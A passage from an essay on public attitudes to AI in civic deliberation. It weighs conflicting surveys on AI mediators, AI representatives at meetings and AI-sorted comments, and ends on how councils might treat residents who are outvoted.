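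Differences in what researchers measured, and in whom, are probably enough to explain why the Habermas Machine's modest lead over human mediators seems to contradict the German survey. Sharoff (2026) points out in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that the German respondents never saw any AI output. Experience may well make people more favourable, but the two studies also asked different questions. Someone can prefer a statement written by AI and still not want to join a discussion that AI runs. The Habermas Machine's users had already agreed to take part in a study, so its results can't show how many people would stay away.

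The German survey also seems to contradict the Collective Intelligence Project's finding that people prefer AI help to human help. Experience with AI explains little of the difference, because it reduced the German penalty only slightly. The project's sample was younger and more digitally engaged, which probably explains part of it. Differences in wording probably explain much of the rest, since the project asked about help with people's own judgment, while most of the German descriptions put AI in charge of part of a group discussion.

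People appear to be more willing to accept AI representatives once they have tried them. Only 9.5 per cent of the project's participants would be comfortable with AI attending a meeting in their place, but in the study by Anthis and colleagues, half preferred an agent to an imagined discussion with other humans. Those participants had just seen an agent represent them, which may have made them more favourable. They were also judging a research exercise on AI safety budgets, where a poor performance would matter less to them than at a meeting about their own street. When they could compare the agent with taking part themselves, most still preferred to take part, which is consistent with the survey.

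Whether people report feeling heard depends on how researchers ask. In a test described in *Lost in Translation* (2025), more than 80 per cent of participants felt "more heard" using a group-discussion system with language models than in an ordinary chat. In the charity discussions, people rated each discussion separately and felt no more heard with an AI facilitator. Wording is a likelier reason for the conflict than experience, which both groups had, because a direct comparison invites people to name a difference.

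### What a majority preference leaves open

Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle how a council should treat people who disagree with the majority. Most people may not want AI to represent their arguments, but about a quarter would accept it. A carer who can't attend evening meetings may realistically have no say without an AI representative, and her neighbours' preference for speaking in person is a poor reason to refuse her one.

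Even if 60 per cent of residents are happy for software to sort their comments, the rest may still have a fair claim to a human reader. Cambridge met that claim by letting people opt out of AI summaries, which created little burden because few did.

These surveys mostly record what people say they would prefer before a decision has gone against them. The experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions* tested the harder case, in which every participant had lost the vote. A council choosing a procedure could ask the groups most likely to be outvoted, such as the traders and disabled residents on the shopping street, what they would need from the process to accept losing.
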